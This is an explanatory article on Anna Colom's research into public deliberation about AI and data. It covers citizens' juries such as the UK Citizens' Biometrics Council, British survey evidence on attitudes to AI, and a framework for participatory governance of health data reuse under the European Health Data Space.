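# Anna Colom on public deliberation and participatory governance of AI

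## Anna Colom's career and the methods she works with

Anna Colom is a political and social scientist who studies how the public can take part in decisions about data and artificial intelligence. She has a degree in journalism from Barcelona and a master's in development studies from SOAS in London. mySociety's speaker biography *Anna Colom*, from her time as a doctoral student, lists her earlier work as a researcher at the London School of Economics and as Senior Research Manager at BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, where she studied media programmes across Africa.

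Her doctorate at the Open University began as a study of digital technology and women's citizenship in Kenya, and widened to include young people in Busia, a county in the west. Colom Miras (2023), in *Citizenship Capabilities and Instant Messaging in Western Kenya*, found that participants valued respect and a sense of mattering as well as a say in decisions, and that private WhatsApp groups could help with both. Writing for Siasa Place, the Kenyan civil society group that had helped with her fieldwork, Colom warned that messaging can exclude people further if its users ignore existing inequalities. The Development Studies Association (2024) highly commended the thesis in its annual prize.

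Colom was Public Participation and Research Lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute on data and AI. She is now Senior Policy Lead at The Data Tank, a Brussels non-profit that promotes the reuse of data for public benefit, according to 4YFN's *Anna Colom* and Tech Policy Press' *Anna Colom*. She is also a visiting scholar at the Open University.

### The participation spectrum

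Public participation is any arrangement by which members of the public inform, influence or share in a decision. It ranges from questionnaires to binding votes, so practitioners classify it by how much influence the public has. A widely used scale, the participation spectrum of the International Association for Public Participation, has five levels. At "inform", the organisation in charge only tells people what it is doing. At "consult", it asks for their views and then decides alone. At "involve", it works with them throughout so that the options reflect their concerns. At "collaborate", it makes them partners in drawing up the options and choosing between them. At "empower", it hands them the decision.

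In *What do the public think about AI?*, Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia (2023) placed four research methods on this scale. The table uses their placements, and the limits in the last column come largely from how each method works.

| Method | Level | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative surveys | Consult | How widely people hold a view, and how that varies between groups and over time | Why they hold it, or what they would think after learning more |
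| Interviews and focus groups | Consult | The kinds of view that exist and the reasons behind them | How common each view is |
| Citizens' juries and assemblies | Involve, collaborate or empower | What a diverse group recommends after weighing evidence together | What the wider population thinks now |
| Co-designed research | Involve, collaborate or empower | How a problem looks to people who live with it and help to set the research question | How far the findings hold for anyone else |

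A survey and a jury provide different information about public views on biometrics, the identification of people from their faces, voices, fingerprints and the like. In 2019 the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed 4,000 UK adults about facial recognition, and 55% wanted the government to limit police use of it. A minister can learn from that figure roughly how much support a limit would have, but not where to set it. When the institute later brought 50 people together to deliberate on biometrics, some of them tried to set the limit, accepting cameras on a crowd outside a railway station but objecting to body-worn cameras because of the effect on Black people and other ethnic minorities. Only another survey could establish how many voters would agree with them.

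Colom's thesis is a fair example of what interviews and focus groups add. She interviewed people in Busia, observed their meetings and WhatsApp groups, and ran a focus group over WhatsApp. "Mattering" emerged from this work as something people wanted from citizenship. A closed questionnaire would have picked it up only if its designer had already thought of it. Interviews can produce rich evidence, but they rank no higher than surveys on the spectrum because the researcher usually sets the question and controls the results.

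The same point explains why juries and co-designed research have a range of levels. Field Reid and colleagues say a jury's level depends on whether its recommendations have consequences. If the body that commissioned the jury ignores them, its members have had no more influence than survey respondents, despite doing far more work.

### How a citizens' jury works

A citizens' jury is a small, diverse group of residents who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Organisers usually choose them partly by lot. Deliberating means learning about an issue and weighing evidence and reasons with other people before reaching a conclusion. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How to make a Citizens’ Biometrics Council* (2021), a jury has 20 to 30 members and meets for two or three workshops, while a citizens' assembly may have 100 or more and run for months. "Mini-public" is the general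 name for both.

The Citizens' Biometrics Council had 50 members, which puts it between the two in size, and it followed the same steps as a jury. The institute first convened it in February 2020, before Colom's time as lead, so it was not her project. The Open University's *COVID-19 highlights digital divide in Kenya* describes her as a doctoral student during the pandemic. The main account of the Council is Peppin's *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (2021). Colom uses the Council as evidence, and the 2023 review she co-wrote quotes its members on surveillance, consent and racial bias.

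The Council's question was "What is or isn't OK when it comes to the use of biometric technologies?" It is about values, so people can answer it without technical training once they know what the technology does. It is also very broad, and the answers ranged from the storage of gym members' data to a new Act of Parliament.

Organisers of public deliberation usually draw names at random and then select among those who accept, so that the group reflects the population. Instead of a lottery, the institute used a market research agency, which recruited people in Bristol and Manchester against nine criteria, including age, ethnicity, disability, working status and attitude to the use of data. This method gives organisers close control over the mix, but people whom the agency does not reach cannot take part. The institute wanted 60 members and ended with 50 after withdrawals during the pandemic.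 It paid members for their time. Peppin acknowledges that a group of this size can never be a statistical sample of the country, and the aim was a wide range of views.

The institute also met separately with three groups that biometric systems are especially likely to harm: people from ethnic minorities, disabled people and LGBTQI+ people. Each group had seven to twelve members and met once before the Council began, to say what it should consider, and once after it finished, to comment on the results. At least one person from each group also sat on the Council.

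Fourteen speakers then gave evidence to the Council, from the Metropolitan Police, regulators, technology companies, universities and the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Members also had news reports, academic research and companies' own material. The institute thought it couldn't produce a neutral briefing, because summarising evidence involves interpreting it, though its staff did summarise some of the material to make it easier to follow. It therefore presented competing views, with advice on balance from an oversight group of specialists, and let members question all of it. Much of the Council's worry was about error, so some speakers asked members what would follow if the technology were completely accurate. Most members thought it would still need safeguards.

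Members spend much of their time in small-group discussion. A facilitator asks the questions, keeps the group on the subject and makes sure everyone gets to speak, without arguing for any answer. Hopkins Van Mil, a firm that specialises in public dialogue, facilitated about 60 hours of workshops for the Council across the Bristol and Manchester groups. The lockdown of March 2020 interrupted the meetings halfway, and they finished on Zoom that October. LGBTQI+ participants observed that the Council talked more about racial injustice than about prejudice against gay and transgender people. Peppin suggests that this may be partly because the Black Lives Matter protests were in the news at the time.

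The Council's members wrote their recommendations in several small groups, whereas some juries agree on a single verdict. The institute published all 30 in the members' own words, as a range of conclusions rather than a consensus. Some of them conflict. For example, one asks for 99% accuracy in police systems and at least 95% elsewhere, while another asks for 100%. Each figure is one small group's view, so a policymaker would be wrong to quote it as the Council's. The recommendations agree much more on regulation. Several call for new legislation, and several call for an independent body with the power to punish misuse.

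In the last step, the commissioner, the body that set up the jury, responds to the recommendations. Public authorities that commission a jury have often promised to listen to its recommendations and act on them. The Ada Lovelace Institute could not promise this because it has no power over biometrics policy, and it told the members so. It could publish the report and press the findings on people who did have power. This left the Council low on the spectrum in 2020 by the test that Field Reid and colleagues apply, because nobody in authority was obliged to answer its members' informed recommendations.

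### The regulator's draft guidance

Two years later the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, did ask for their views while it was drafting guidance for organisations that use biometric data. It had considered the Council's recommendations and wanted to know whether the members thought its proposals met them. Thirty-two of the 50 volunteered within two days, and 30 took part in three online workshops in November 2022, which lasted a little over five hours in total. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023) describes the workshops.

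Members broadly welcomed the guidance. Many said it dealt with concerns they had raised in 2020, such as bias and transparency, though a good number still worried about consent. Their main doubt was whether it would bind anyone. Asked whether rules or guidance mattered more, 25 of 29 chose rules. Some pointed out that a fine of several million pounds is a cost of doing business to a company worth billions, and others wondered how the ICO would find out who was collecting biometric data. Many still wanted new legislation, which the ICO cannot pass.

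The ICO published its draft for public consultation in August 2023, the same day the workshop report came out. It said that the members had helped it in "framing what the law expects organisations to do". It did not say in that acknowledgement which passages it had changed because of them, so their influence on the text is hard to measure. The Ada Lovelace Institute makes larger claims in *Public Participation & Research*, which credits evidence from the Council with informing the EU's AI Act and a UK data protection bill, but does not trace any particular clause to that evidence.

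This exercise's place on the spectrum is debatable, but it seems to fall between "consult" and "involve", at or below the bottom of the range that the 2023 review gives for juries. The regulator came back to the same people with a draft that took account of their earlier work, which is more than most consultations offer, though it kept every decision for itself.

### The influence of experts on jurors

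Jurors depend heavily on what the organisers choose to show them. This effect was unusually clear in a one-day jury in the summer of 2019. Twelve people met to draw up criteria for trustworthy data-driven systems, and two of the organisers gave the expert talks. Before the first talk, the jurors had listed things such as transparency, personal control and regulation. The speaker then described five benefits and five risks of these systems. Most of the questions afterwards were about the last risk, that people defer to computers because computers seem objective.

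The jurors then added six criteria to their list, four of them directly related to that risk, including a demand that humans always oversee data systems. None of the six made the top five when the jurors ranked the list before lunch, but by the end of the day a requirement for human fail-safes was among the jury's final five criteria. Earlier research on public attitudes to data had not found that preference.

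A jury exists so that people can learn, so a change of mind after a talk is not a fault in itself. But if the speaker had ended on a different risk, the jury might have produced a different list. The facilitator also had some influence, because she worded the criteria as the jurors called them out.

Having fourteen speakers instead of two spreads this influence but doesn't remove it. Three of the Council's speakers, from the ICO, the Metropolitan Police and the identity-checking company Yoti, also sat on the seven-person oversight group that advised on the balance of the evidence. The institute had called for a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019, before it convened the Council. The ICO and the institute gave the presentations in November 2022, when the ICO's own plans were under discussion. The members were still blunt about the ICO's lack of "teeth", so they could clearly resist a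 briefing.

Peppin reports no notable differences between the themes raised in Bristol and Manchester. This is some reassurance that the results did not depend on who took part. But both groups followed the same workshop structure, so comparing them cannot show how different speakers would have affected the recommendations.

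## The 2023 review of what the public think about AI

Colom wrote *What do the public think about AI?* with Roshni Modhvadia and Octavia Field Reid (then Octavia Reeve). They aimed it at policymakers and published it in October 2023, shortly before the UK government's AI Safety Summit. The PDF edition lists Colom as the contact for the work.

The 2023 review was a rapid review, which is quicker and less complete than a systematic one. The authors searched online by keyword, added the institute's own research and studies received through professional networks, and kept those whose methods they judged sound. They then used thematic analysis to sort the findings into recurring themes. The evidence came from 14 representative surveys, nine deliberative processes, six sets of interviews or focus groups, and one piece of co-designed research. Most of it was from the UK and dated from 2018 or later.

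Field Reid and colleagues do not list their search terms or quality criteria, so nobody else could repeat the search exactly. They also rely heavily on the institute's own work, including the Citizens' Biometrics Council, so some of the consistency they describe across different methods is between studies by the same organisation.

### What people welcomed and what worried them

Many of the review's figures come from *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey of 4,010 adults in Britain by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The fieldwork took place in November and December 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after it began, so the results reflect opinion before most people had come across a capable chatbot.

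The researchers described 17 uses of AI, from unlocking a phone with one's face to autonomous weapons, and each person answered questions about nine of them. People rated the benefit of each use and their concern about it separately, on scales that the researchers coded from 0 to 3. The researchers then subtracted concern from benefit to get a "net benefit" score. For example, a use that someone rated very beneficial (3) and somewhat concerning (2) scored +1.

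Majorities thought 11 of the 17 uses were beneficial. AI that predicts the risk of cancer from a scan ranked highest, with 88% considering it beneficial. The uses that concerned the most people were driverless cars (72%) and autonomous weapons (71%). People often worried about uses they approved of. Even with cancer scans, 56% feared that doctors would rely too much on the technology and 47% thought it would be hard to know who was responsible for a mistake.

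The use of AI in recruitment drew some of the strongest objections. Almost two thirds (64%) worried that employers would rely too heavily on AI instead of their own judgement, and 61% worried that AI would take less account of an applicant's circumstances. The interviews and workshops in the review help explain why. In workshops in Finland, Germany, the UK and the United States, people doubted that software could give someone a chance, or be lenient after a catastrophe in their life. An American in another study thought it unfair that an algorithm could undo everything a person had worked for.

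### The demand for regulation with "teeth"

In the 2022 survey, 62% of people said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and 59% chose procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision. An independent regulator was the most popular choice to be responsible for safety, at 41%, though people could choose only two bodies. Among 18 to 24-year-olds, 43% wanted the companies that develop AI to be responsible, compared with 17% of people over 55.

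Field Reid and colleagues sum up the evidence as a demand for independent regulation with "teeth". The survey alone does not quite support this, because a person can feel more comfortable with a law in place without thinking the law worthwhile. The demand for "teeth" comes mainly from deliberation. Members of the Biometrics Council wanted penalties proportionate to the offence, and a citizens' jury on the use of data in pandemics wanted an independent regulator that included citizens.

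Part of the reason is distrust of private companies. 66% would be concerned if a private company built a system for assessing welfare claims, and 42% would still be concerned if university researchers built it. In a survey by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, only 43% trusted big technology companies to handle data safely, effectively, transparently and accountably, and 30% trusted social media companies to do so. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of American and British opinion, found broad support for regulation but little trust in either companies or governments to carry it out on their own.

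The evidence on explanations is less settled than the review's headline suggests. Only 10% of people in the 2022 survey put accuracy ahead of an explanation, while 31% wanted humans to make all the decisions and explain them. People presented with a system for detecting tax fraud wanted to know why it might flag them so that they could clear their names. But the review also cites Nussberger and colleagues' 2022 paper, *Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. Field Reid and colleagues accept that the preference varies with the stakes and with whether the explanation is useful to the person who gets it.

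### Is it useful to ask about "AI" in general?

The review concludes that "there isn't one 'AI'", so a question about AI in general produces an answer of little use to policymakers. It cites an Office for National Statistics survey in which the most common view of AI's effect on society was neutral. A neutral answer could come from someone with no opinion, or from someone who strongly supports using AI to detect cancer and strongly opposes using it to automate hiring. In *How do people feel about AI?*, a later presentation on the institute's surveys, Modhvadia likewise describes earlier research as offering a choice between "helpful" and "harmful".

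The second Ada-Turing survey, in late 2024, supports the inference. In it, 63% thought general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT beneficial, but only 36% thought so of mental health chatbots, even though both can use the same underlying technology. A minister who knew only the public's view of "AI chatbots" would be badly placed to decide whether the health service should offer one.

Only 19% of people in the 2022 survey had heard of AI that assesses welfare claims. Most of the others were judging something they had just read about for the first time, in a description of a few sentences, and the wording may have affected their answers. The description of robotic care assistants, for instance, included the reassurance that a human would be on call.

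People who were more comfortable with new technology saw more net benefit in all 17 uses of AI. This is partly circular, since the comfort scale included a question on whether new technologies make society better or worse, but it does suggest that people bring a general outlook to every use and that this outlook is worth measuring.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute did not fully follow their own principle either. Their survey asked about regulation for AI as a whole, which they list among its limitations. The 62% who said laws would make them more comfortable with AI were therefore answering the kind of general question that the review warns about, and their answers don't show whether they had hiring software or phone locks in mind.

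Finally, some worries are about AI as a whole, and a list of uses is likely to miss them. Recent American polls have included direct questions about these worries. AP-NORC (October 2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of US adults held that view and 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data (November 2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five surveys and also reported a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These figures are for Americans and should not be taken as evidence of British opinion, but they do show that general questions are useful when the subject is AI as a whole.

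### Does concern come from ignorance?

The second inference is that lack of knowledge is not the only reason people worry about AI. Policymakers and companies sometimes assume that it is, and that better information would therefore bring support. Field Reid and colleagues point out that people with degrees, and people who felt well informed about technology, were less likely to see facial recognition, eligibility systems and targeted advertising as beneficial.

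The survey data support a narrower claim than "the more people know, the more they worry". Much depends on what counts as knowledge:

| Measure | 2022 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Having a degree | Less net benefit on most uses, though several differences were not statistically significant; more for autonomous weapons | Less net benefit on most uses, except driverless cars and robotic care assistants |
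| Having heard of the particular use | More net benefit on seven uses in health, science, education and robotics; less for targeted advertising | More net benefit on six of eight uses; the exceptions were police facial recognition and general-purpose chatbots |

Graduates tend to be more critical, while people who have heard of a particular use mostly think better of it. Targeted advertising is an exception, which supports the review's statement that higher awareness goes with more concern about some technologies. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, also reports that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic.

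One of the review's supporting examples is weak. The Pew Research Center found in 2023 that Americans who had heard a lot about AI were 16 points more likely than in December 2022 to be more concerned than excited. Because this finding does not compare them with people who had heard little, it cannot show that being informed about AI is associated with being concerned about it.

All of these are correlations. People who like a technology may read more about it, which would produce a link between awareness and approval without any learning. A degree may stand for something else, such as a person's job or politics. According to NatCen's *Political attitudes shape public perceptions of artificial intelligence* (2025), political values strongly influence views of AI, and neither Ada-Turing analysis took them into account. (NatCen, the National Centre for Social Research, runs the long-standing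 British Social Attitudes survey.)

The differences between education groups also change direction depending on the question asked. Parker (2025), an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, reports in *Great (public) expectations* that people without higher education were among those who thought AI most likely to affect them badly. A graduate can disapprove of facial recognition without expecting to suffer from it, while someone with no qualifications may expect to lose out from AI without objecting to any particular use.

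If ignorance were the main cause of concern, graduates should be the least worried, but about most uses of AI they aren't. The Biometrics Council offers a better test because it followed the same people as they learned, and most of them still wanted safeguards at the end. A government probably can't resolve public worry with an information campaign alone, though the evidence does not show that information would make people more worried.

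### Gaps in the evidence

Field Reid and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their evidence. It came mostly from English-speaking Western countries, and they found few studies of the people AI is most likely to harm. The 2022 survey had only 90 Black respondents, too few for reliable estimates. The review relied on a single qualitative study for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. People in that study liked the idea of AI sifting large amounts of data but feared for jobs and disliked its lack of emotion. One participant who worked in education wondered whether setting up a model and checking its marking would take longer than marking the work themselves.

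The second Ada-Turing survey was partly an attempt to fill these gaps. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that researchers surveyed 3,513 people across the UK in October and November 2024, with extra respondents who were Black or Asian, had low incomes or had few digital skills. They struggled to reach their target of at least 380 Black respondents, because the panel had only 353 Black members and just 198 replied when all were invited.

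Police facial recognition concerned 57% of Black and 52% of Asian respondents, compared with 39% of the public. But both groups were more positive than average about driverless cars, care robots and both kinds of chatbot, and 80% of each group thought general-purpose chatbots beneficial. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore overgeneralised in its press release, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), when it said that underrepresented groups reported more concern and saw AI as less beneficial. That description fits people on low incomes better, since they saw less net benefit in most uses even after the researchers allowed for age, education and other differences.

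There is also much more evidence on foundation models now. By late 2024, 61% of people had heard of large language models, the foundation models that produce text, and 40% had used them. The most common worry, at 66%, was that the models would weaken people's problem-solving and critical thinking. Unlike the fears in 2022, which were about what an institution may do to people with AI, this one is about what people may do to themselves by using it.

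The survey was part of Public Voices in AI, a publicly funded programme that also produced an evidence review of over 320 items, more than ten times the number of studies in the 2023 review. The Western bias is harder to correct from Britain. GovAI notes that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in Britain or the United States, so the 2023 findings may not hold outside the West.

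### British opinion since 2022

The two surveys give similar figures for benefit and higher ones for concern.

| Share of people who | Britain, late 2022 | UK, late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Thought AI that predicts cancer risk beneficial | 88% | 86% |
| Thought police facial recognition beneficial | 86% | 91% |
| Were concerned about AI that assesses welfare claims | 44% | 59% |
| Were concerned about robotic care assistants | 48% | 58% |
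| Were concerned about driverless cars | 72% | 75% |
| Had heard of AI that assesses welfare claims | 19% | 18% |
| Would be more comfortable with laws and regulations | 62% | 72% |
| Would be more comfortable with appeal procedures | 59% | 65% |

The Ada Lovelace Institute advises caution with these comparisons. The surveys had different samples, and only the second included Northern Ireland. The institute says that concern rose significantly for all six uses that appear in both surveys. NatCen, which carried out the fieldwork in 2024, reports a significant rise for five in *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, leaving out driverless cars. The three-point rise for driverless cars is small enough to explain the disagreement, but the 15-point rise for welfare claims is much harder to attribute to sampling.

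Support for an independent regulator was 41% in 2022 and 58% in 2024, but these figures can't safely be compared because the first survey limited people to two answers and the institute's report on the second mentions no limit. In 2024, 58% of people also chose the companies that develop AI, so many evidently want both a regulator and responsible companies.

The institute ran another poll, of 1,928 UK adults, in late 2025. Parker reports that 89% thought it important for AI to be independently regulated, and 1% thought it not at all important. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* describes the same 89% as supporting an independent regulator with enforcement powers, which is a more specific proposal. Parker also reports that 89% wanted government or regulators to be able to halt the use of harmful tools and 82% wanted compulsory safety testing, which suggests that enforcement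 powers are popular too.

Calling regulation important is easy, so the questions that mention a trade-off are more informative. In the same poll, 89% agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. Almost three quarters would restrict or ban some uses on ethical or social grounds despite an economic benefit. Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, which may inflate the first two figures but cannot explain why the third is low.

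Hersey (2025), in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*, noted that the poll appeared a day after the technology minister had effectively dismissed an overarching AI bill. Parker reported that 84% of people were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI.

Opinion on data follows a similar pattern, but people seem to care about what an organisation wants the data for as well as who it is. In the 2024 survey, 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing data about them with private companies to train AI. The UK's science and technology ministry, DSIT, found in its 2025/2026 survey that 75% of adults were comfortable with the public sector using data to uncover patterns and trends, but only 54% with businesses doing so. When the purpose was to make better decisions and deliver services,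 the figures were almost equal, at 79% for the public sector and 77% for businesses.

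## Who should decide how health data are reused

In *A polytopic approach to democratising decision-making on health data reuse*, Colom and Marta Poblet, a law and technology scholar who has written about democracy and linked data, examine who should decide how health data are reused in the European Union. Surveys can measure how people feel about sharing data with companies, but they cannot settle who should decide whether a particular hospital may share its records. Colom and Poblet's framework is in effect a checklist of six things to consider when working out who should take part in a decision, where and how.

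### The limits of individual consent

Data reuse, or secondary use, means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. For example, a hospital tests a patient's blood as part of her treatment, and years later researchers use the result to look for early signs of liver cancer. Her consent to the test did not cover the research, which nobody had planned at the time.

Asking her again for consent can be impossible or impractical when the data come from routine care, as the OECD points out in *We have a lot of valuable health data* (2025). Australia, Finland, France, Germany and the UK therefore allow reuse in the public interest without consent, subject to stronger privacy safeguards.

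Colom and Poblet's deeper objection is that people consent as individuals to reuse that often affects others. A person's genome also contains information about their brothers and sisters. A hospital may use a thousand patients' records to decide how to treat another patient, who was never asked. They draw on Jeni Tennison, a data policy specialist, and call data a "relational" good because data connect people who may never meet. They add that data can lose their context when they are shared. For instance, a diagnosis code entered for billing may mislead a researcher who takes it for a full description of the illness.

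The relational argument shows that one person can't consent for everyone affected, but it doesn't follow that everyone affected should share in the decision. The law could protect them in other ways, such as by banning discrimination. Doctors have always used what they learn from one patient to treat the next, and few people would want a veto over that.

The case for participation also depends on social licence, a community's acceptance of an activity, which legal permission alone does not secure. Colom and Poblet quote a 2015 paper by Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods on care.data, a scheme to gather English GPs' records in a central database. The scheme had a legal basis, but NHS England postponed it in 2014 after protests about how poorly the public had been informed and about companies' access to the data. The government closed it in 2016. Acceptance also varies between countries. The OECD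 cites studies in which trust in data sharing, even with anonymisation, ranged from 88% in Israel to 55% in the UK.

Colom and Poblet agree with the OECD that consent is weak, but they differ in emphasis on what should compensate for it. The OECD wants clear legal criteria, technical safeguards and fewer approval steps. It also wants meaningful public involvement, but it mainly suggests surveys and awareness campaigns, which belong at the two lowest levels of the participation spectrum. Colom and Poblet want people to share in making the decisions.

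### The European Health Data Space

Their case study is the European Health Data Space (EHDS), an EU regulation and the infrastructure it requires. It should let patients share their records with doctors in other member states, and let researchers, companies and policymakers reuse health data. The regulation came into force on 26 March 2025. Most of its rules on reuse apply from March 2029, and full operation, including the admission of countries outside the EU, will take until March 2034.

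Each member state must designate a Health Data Access Body, which assesses applications from research teams and decides whether to issue a permit. If it does, the hospital or other data holder must supply the data, and the team analyses them in a secure computing environment. The French Ministry of Health, in *The French National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence and Health Data* (2025), describes compulsory supply as the regulation's major change. It gives time limits of eight months for access to pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, and nine months for anonymous data.

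The EHDS allows health data to be reused without prior consent, but people have the right to refuse at any time without giving a reason. Colom and Poblet say little about this right. Some of the critics they cite were writing in 2023 about a draft that lacked it, so those criticisms are partly out of date.

The right to refuse doesn't answer the relational objection, though. A woman who refuses can keep her own record out of future research, but researchers can still use other people's records to draw conclusions about people like her. If many members of one community refuse, the data will also represent that community less well.

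### The six dimensions

Colom and Poblet picture their framework as a six-dimensional cube, a type of polytope (a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions). If each dimension offered just two options, each of the cube's 64 corners would represent one combination. Using the framework involves no calculation. The cube is a metaphor meant to discourage policymakers from considering one dimension, such as legal compliance, in isolation.

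The first dimension is the type and meaning of the data. The regulation lists 17 categories for reuse, including medical records, genetic data, readings from wellness apps, biobanks and, once the results are published, research questionnaires. *Collective Governance of Health Data* (Santamaria Echeverria, 2025) reproduces part of the list. "Meaning" refers to what kind of good data are, which scholars dispute. Some treat them as a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others, and some as a commons, a club good or private property. The answer affects who has a claim to decide. An owner can decide alone, but if data are relational, other people have an interest too.

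The governance instrument is the kind of rule under discussion, which may be a law, a code of practice, a policy or a set of ethical principles. National authorities will apply the EHDS as law, but Colom and Poblet think its success will also depend on whether hospitals' own practices let patients take part.

Scale has three levels: micro (a hospital or data cooperative), meso (a country) and macro (the EU). At the micro level, Belgium's seven university hospitals have written a common position on reusing their data. People at this level can do more than sign a form. Patients can sit on an advisory board, and members of a cooperative can help write its statutes.

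The fourth dimension is the model of democracy. Colom and Poblet mention deliberation, representative democracy with its votes and petitions, and rights that people claim from the bottom up. They also mention sociocracy and consensus democracy, which organisations use internally. A method that works for a cooperative of 200 members may not work for a continent.

Who participates affects data quality as well as justice. Colom and Poblet give the example of sickle cell disease. Health services have often treated people with the disease badly, so some may be reluctant to trust those services with data that could improve their care. Colom and Poblet also cite the European Patients' Forum, which represents 78 organisations and complained in 2022 that the EU had not consulted patients enough on access procedures and opt-outs. Elsewhere they give the same forum as an example of participation in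 drafting the EHDS, so patients evidently had some part in it, though less than they wanted.

The last dimension is the stage of reuse, which may include identifying a need, giving access, governance, management, and monitoring and evaluation. When France developed its Health Data Hub, a public body that helps researchers obtain health data, it held public consultations at the stage of identifying a need. Hospitals and regional health authorities then helped settle the practical rules for sharing.

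### A Spanish hospital's cancer records

Colom and Poblet mention a hospital in Spain that shares cancer registry data with the European Network of Cancer Registries. They use this example only to show how the three scales interact. The other rows of the table are a hypothetical extension of it.

| Dimension | What it could mean for the cancer records | In the paper's example? |
|---|---|---|
| Type and meaning of data | Diagnosis, treatment and survival, perhaps with genetic results that also concern relatives | No |
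| Governance instrument | The hospital's rules, Spanish data protection law and the EHDS regulation | Yes, as part of scale |
| Scale | The hospital, Spain and the EU, all at once | Yes |
| Model of democracy | A patients' board at the hospital, a citizens' jury for national policy, elected legislators for EU law | No |
| Who participates | People treated for cancer, relatives, and other residents who may benefit from the research | No |
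| Stage of reuse | Deciding what to share, then who may use it, then checking what they did with it | No |

The exercise identifies people whom a single consultation could miss. Someone with a very rare cancer in a small town may be recognisable without a name, so the hospital has a reason to seek out such patients before it decides how much detail to release. The hospital would also need to know what cancer patients care about. In *What patients value in data reuse for oncology research*, Lalova-Spinks investigates this question in Belgium and describes it as still open.

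The framework is less useful when decisions at different levels conflict. Colom and Poblet stress that the levels interact, but they offer no rule for which should prevail. For example, the patients' board might want to keep genetic results out of commercial research while the national access body grants a company a permit for them. Once the EHDS rules apply, the hospital will generally have to supply the data, so its patients may have less say in 2029 than they do now.

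### A standing citizens' jury

Colom and Poblet's most concrete proposal is that a standing citizens' jury could complement the oversight of each Health Data Access Body. Unlike most juries of this kind, which normally disband after answering one question, it would continue for as long as the access body made decisions. They give the proposal one sentence and don't specify the jury's powers, its term or what it would examine.

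The jury could hardly examine every request. According to the OECD, approval can already involve two or three government entities and take up to 18 months, and another step would add to the delay. The jury could more practically set general criteria, such as when a company's research is in the public interest, and then check a sample of past decisions against them. The EHDS makes the access body responsible for permits, so the jury could probably only advise on individual cases. Members who served for years would gain expertise but become less like ordinary residents, while replacing them often would mean training new people each time.

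### The French citizens' committee of 2024

Colom and Poblet cite the French Citizens Committee for Digital Health as an example of deliberation on the European Health Data Space (EHDS). The health ministry's digital delegation convened about 30 people, chosen by lot, for three weekends in October and November 2024. It asked them what rules France should adopt to allow good use of health data while earning citizens' trust. The participants heard from delegation officials, doctors' representatives, security and ethics specialists, drug companies, patient associations and speakers from four other EU countries. The committee's report, *Avis du comité citoyen* (Délégation au numérique en santé, 2024), contains 52 recommendations.

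Members accepted reuse by default with a right to withdraw, and recommended the same system for the whole EU. But they thought this system would be ethical only if people understood it. They asked for surveys to find out whether citizens know that researchers use their data and how to refuse. They also wanted a simple form in Mon espace santé, France's online health record. They wondered how people who refused could be sure the system had respected their choice. Some would suspend the right to refuse in a major health crisis, while others thought this would damage trust and give conspiracy theorists an argument.

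The committee's members described patients as the owners of their personal data until anonymisation, but insisted that patients must not be able to sell the data. This unusual kind of ownership fits Colom and Poblet's relational view fairly well, and it also shows why the meaning of data is hard to define.

The committee made 52 recommendations, none of them for a standing jury. It wanted associations of health service users to have the right to inspect all requests for access and to refer abuses to CNIL, the French data protection authority. It also wanted a compulsory ethics committee for every health data warehouse, and a European ethics committee that citizens could contact. Its members, themselves citizens chosen by lot, looked mainly to organised groups and regulators for continuing oversight. Their report is not evidence of demand for a standing jury, although they did not reject the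 idea.

It is unclear how much influence the committee had. Colom and Poblet, citing the OECD, report that government strategies have taken up at least 50% of the recommendations, but this figure may belong to a different committee. In the preface to the 2024 report, the delegation says that the authorities had already carried out more than half of the recommendations from the previous year's committee, which dealt with prevention. This committee's 52 recommendations were still too new for such a count, though a later one may exist.

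The French Ministry of Health's July 2025 strategy overlaps with what the citizens' committee recommended. For example, it includes work on a single portal where people can exercise their rights over reuse. The committee had also asked for sovereign infrastructure, and the strategy plans secure, French-certified hosting for the Health Data Hub. But a law of May 2024 had already required such hosting, five months before the committee first met. In the strategy's introduction, the ministry credits an existing advisory committee, a 2024 report and more than 300 pieces of feedback, but does not name the citizens' committee. Counting the recommendations that match government policy would therefore overstate the effect of the citizens' committee.

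In *Pérenniser la participation citoyenne à la politique du numérique en santé*, the French government undertook to convene a committee of citizens and patient representatives every year. This is closer to a standing arrangement than a single exercise would be, but each meeting takes up a new question, so nobody returns to check how officials are applying the earlier answers. A standing jury would add that follow-up.

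### Patient involvement in the EHDS

Colom and Poblet's claim that the public had a limited part in drafting the EHDS needs some qualification. TEHDAS, a joint project of EU countries to prepare for the EHDS, consulted citizens and used the results in its recommendations on involving them, *Recommandations sur l'engagement des citoyens dans l'Espace Européen des Données de Santé*. The consultation left the decisions to governments and the European Commission. In *The European Health Data Space*, Cervera de la Cruz, Lalova-Spinks and Shabani see the regulation as an opportunity to engage citizens in governance, but it remains unclear how far citizens will share in overseeing reuse.

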